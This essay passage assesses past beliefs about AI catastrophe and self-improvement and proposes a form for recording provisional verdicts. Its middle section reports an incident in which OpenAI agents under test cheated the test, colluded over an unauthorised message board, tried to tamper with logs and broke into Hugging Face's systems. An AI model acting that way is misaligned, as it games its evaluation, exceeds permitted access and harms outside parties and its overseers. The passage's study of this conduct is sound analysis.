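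Two of El Louadi's graphs are weaker evidence than they look. One shows smooth progress, without the sudden jump that an intelligence explosion would produce. But he used a standard formula to calculate how well the models should perform given the growth in computing power, instead of plotting measured results. A curve made this way stays smooth as long as spending on computers grows smoothly, so it could not have shown AI improving itself.

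The other graph compares spending on research with yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. Spending rose from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion, while the yearly gain fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. El Louadi interprets this as diminishing returns. That may be right, but gains would have to shrink anyway as scores approached the maximum of 100. A student who improves from 92 to 96 halves her mistakes but gains fewer points than one who improves from 40 to 56.

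El Louadi also argues that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical. This depends on whether anyone should have expected one by now. I. J. Good's 1965 argument starts from a machine cleverer than any person, and no such machine existed in 2025. *AI 2027* put the explosion in 2027, so someone who believed it would, like El Louadi, have expected no explosion by November 2025. The absence of one by then is therefore hardly evidence for either view over the other.

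His claim about self-improvement was still reasonable when he made it. He observed that human researchers had thought of every major advance in model design since 2023, and that attempts at self-improvement had levelled off after a cycle or two. By the end of 2026 the claim needed more qualification. Anthropic reported in September that AI had not produced a sustained doubling of the company's pace of research. METR then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

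In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from this that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even with their most aggressive model, they had put the chance of an effect that large by November at less than 4 per cent. They now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. By this they mean, roughly, an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human researchers.

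METR's figures are estimates for one company, with a wide range, and 1.7 is still short of a doubling. El Louadi's statement was still true in November 2026 by his strict definition, which required "sustained, open-ended, autonomous self-improvement". Lifland and colleagues implicitly agree that AI could not yet replace the people doing the work, since they place the superhuman researcher in the future. But El Louadi also wrote that progress was "entirely dependent" on resources that humans control. If METR is even roughly right, that is no longer true, because AI now does part of the work of making better AI.

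Not everyone drew the same conclusion from METR's estimate. In his 18 November newsletter, *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi agreed that people should expect faster progress. But he put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under half, and worried that some people were overreacting. He also thought many of them were only catching up with what the companies had been saying for months. "Past predictive failures are not what is important," he wrote, because what matters is what happens next. That may be good advice for someone deciding what to do about AI, but those failures are part of what a historian studies.

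El Louadi's claim about lethal misalignment also remained true, because no AI with aims of its own had caused mass deaths. But such deaths are an odd thing to look for in the record. If they had happened, hardly anyone would still be asking for evidence of the danger. An "intractable" problem is no easier to observe, since an unsolved problem may be unsolvable or may only need more time. El Louadi says that rates of catastrophic failure have fallen "by orders of magnitude year after year", which would be important evidence on his side, but he cites no source.

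He does not define strategic awareness. If it means that AI systems, without being told to, plan over several days to evade the people supervising them, a case appeared in July 2026.

### What the Hugging Face incident bears on

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for others to use. Two METR staff members and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices.

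Greenblatt (2026) summarised the findings in a post with the same title. OpenAI was running about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes to test how well they could find and exploit software vulnerabilities. The agents used a message board that nobody had authorised. Within four hours they had found a way to cheat on the whole test. They then worked together for days to get the scoring program to accept the cheating, and tried to tamper with logs.

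The incident bears on the five sub-claims to very different degrees:

| Sub-claim | What the incident adds |
|---|---|
| AI will exceed human ability in most fields | A little; it shows skill at hacking and at working together |
| AI may pursue goals its makers did not intend | A lot for the weak version, less for the claim that such goals last |
| People may be unable to correct it | Some; supervision failed for days, but this was no test of whether people could retrain the agents |
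| The harm could be catastrophic | Little; the agents got into another company's systems, which is far from a disaster |
| This could happen within a stated time | Almost nothing |

Someone could object to the entry about goals as they could to the one about the boat-racing program. OpenAI wanted to know how good the agents were at hacking, but it gave them a score to raise, and they tried to raise it. A reader commenting on the attack suggested that an AI trying very hard to finish a task will find it useful to communicate, hide information and influence whoever is judging it. This makes the agents less mysterious but no safer, since MIRI had warned of this kind of behaviour in 2017.

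The incident also bears on Barnett's dispute. According to the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, one agent noticed what another was doing, described it as malicious and declined to take part. Many others carried on. They may also have recognised that it was wrong and gone ahead anyway, as the older argument about caring predicts, or they may never have considered it. Barnett's forecast about the cauldron looks weaker than it did in 2023, although a contest in breaking into software is very different from a household chore.

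The investigators didn't settle why the agents behaved as they did. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR wants investigators to answer after such incidents, including whether particular training runs rewarded the behaviour, whether the agents actively deceived people and whether they would have gone further in other circumstances. If one faulty training run caused the behaviour and a repair fixes it, the incident is weak evidence about future systems. The strong version of the sub-claim about goals becomes more likely if the behaviour returns after several repairs.

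The investigators also worked under restrictions. According to their report, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions except where the report notes it. One LessWrong reader still criticised OpenAI for demanding very restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent inquiry. He wanted the kind of access that American air-crash investigators get. Six days was enough to establish roughly what happened, but readers outside OpenAI have to take much of it on trust.

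Ajeya Cotra of METR, one of the investigators, admitted in a personal essay on Planned Obsolescence that the attack had surprised her. She called it "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get". People who had long feared such behaviour could read this as vindication, but a warning shot comes before a more dangerous one, so the term, like "foresaw", depends on an event that hasn't happened.

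Others saw no vindication. A reader of the August timelines update thought that most of the public had never heard of the attack, and that the great majority of those who had reacted to it dismissed it as hype. This was also an impression, and the same reader went on to warn the forecasters against trusting theirs. Investigators have documented the break-in, so "hype" is the wrong word for it, but the word could still turn out to fit a claim that the break-in shows extinction is near.

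### A form for provisional verdicts

A historian can avoid many of these difficulties by filling in the same form for every belief she judges. The form records the belief in its original words, who held it and when, which of the five questions she is asking about it, the evidence, her verdict and its date, her confidence, and what would overturn the verdict.

The original words come first because people often argue against a paraphrase, as El Louadi did. Confidence matters because "true" or "false" suits only predictions made with certainty. *2025 in AI predictions* records that someone gave a 60 per cent chance to an OpenAI model solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems in 2025, and marks this "False". The event didn't happen, but a 60 per cent forecast allows for that. A Brier score would penalise the forecast much less than a claim of certainty.

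People who give provisional verdicts most often leave out what would change their minds. *Situational Awareness, a two-year scorecard*, which grades Leopold Aschenbrenner's forecasts of very fast progress, is an exception because it lists the conditions under which its author would change the grades. Writing such a list makes it harder to explain away contrary evidence later.

The form below covers a one-sentence warning from MIRI's 2017 agenda and a sceptical prediction from *My AI Predictions for 2027*. The sceptic thought *AI 2027* was "way off" and realised he couldn't gloat at Christmas 2027 unless he first put his own view on record.

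| | A warning | A sceptical prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Original words | A superintelligent AI "may find clever, unintended ways to achieve the specific goals that it is given" | "AI is still not meaningfully self-improving" |
| Source and date | MIRI's technical agenda, 2017 | *My AI Predictions for 2027*, written in 2025 about the end of 2027 |
| Standard | Is it true of systems that exist now? | Will it be true at the end of 2027? "Meaningfully" means that AI makes progress at a leading company at least 1.5 times as fast |
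| Evidence | The boat-racing program of 2016; the Hugging Face incident | METR's estimate for Anthropic, from which Lifland and colleagues derive 1.7 |
| Verdict, November 2026 | True of some existing systems; unresolved for superintelligent ones | Not yet due, but probably wrong |
| Confidence | About 95 per cent | About 70 per cent |
| What would overturn it | Evidence that people had told the agents to cheat, and a similar explanation for the other known cases | A much lower estimate from METR or others, or a return to the old pace during 2027 |

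The verdict on the warning is so narrow that it gets high confidence. MIRI was writing about superintelligent systems, and none exists to test. The boat-racing program came a year before the agenda, so MIRI can't take much credit for foresight about simpler systems. A verdict on whether the evidence of 2017 justified the belief would be favourable, because the agenda said only that a superintelligent system "may" behave this way, and a much simpler one already had.

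Nobody can judge the sceptical prediction without first deciding what "meaningfully" means. The threshold of 1.5 is a choice, and anyone who sets it after seeing METR's estimate may be choosing the result too. With a threshold of 2, the prediction would still hold. If its author meant improvement without any human help, it may well hold until 2028. He could also be right by luck, if companies stopped building more capable systems for safety reasons. The form should then record that the prediction came true but that his reasons for it had not been tested.

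He also predicted that "nothing particularly scary happens" beyond the "hype-driven scariness" of 2025. This is harder to judge because, although Cotra found the break-in "absolutely wild", anyone who considers the reaction to it hype can say that the prediction allowed for it. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and prominent critic of AI companies, made a more specific prediction, that no single system would solve more than 4 tasks on an agreed list by the end of 2025. The number and deadline let his opponents check it without asking him what he meant.

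### Revising a verdict

Within nine months the same group of forecasters published three assessments of *AI 2027*:

| Date | How reality compared with *AI 2027* | What the group measured |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | About 65 per cent of the pace | Many measures, averaged by category |
| August 2026 | 70 to 90 per cent of the pace | A similar set, without some of the old predictions |
| November 2026 | Five months ahead | Only how much AI was speeding up AI progress, using METR's estimate for Anthropic |

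In the last row, the group switched to a different measure, one on which it had given itself its worst grade in February. Someone who reads only that row might miss this and think the forecast had been too cautious all along. The group may have graded itself too harshly in February, METR's estimate may be too high now, or AI may really have begun to speed up research much more during 2026. A reader can consider these explanations only because the earlier gradings are still online.

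A historian who changes her mind should add a new, dated verdict and leave the old one where readers can find it. The *AI 2027* website does this on a small scale. In November 2025 the group added a dated note to the scenario, explaining that 2027 had been its single most likely year for human-level general AI and that its median estimates had been somewhat later. The original text remains beside the note. Huw Price did much the same when he reprinted his essays on cold fusion without correcting his hopes for Andrea Rossi.

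She should also note whether she is revising a verdict because of new evidence or a new standard. METR's estimate was new evidence, whereas dropping a prediction from an average, or replacing a survey that had disappointing results, changes the standard. There can be good reasons to change it, but the old and new verdicts then answer different questions.

A verdict on one sub-claim does not automatically apply to the others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, for example, warns against assuming that everyone who expects human-level AI late also expects slow progress on benchmarks. Some expect fast progress but think benchmarks are a poor guide to how close such AI is. A year of record scores might therefore refute one sceptic's view but not another's.

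The same caution applies to the belief in catastrophe as a whole. Someone who gives each of the five sub-claims a 63 per cent chance, as in the earlier example, gives all of them together about 10 per cent. Suppose the Hugging Face incident makes her certain that AI may pursue goals its makers did not intend. If nothing else changes, her figure rises to 0.63 to the fourth power, or about 16 per cent, and she would still think that the catastrophe will probably not happen. The incident might also change her view of whether people can correct such systems, but she would need to give separate reasons for that.
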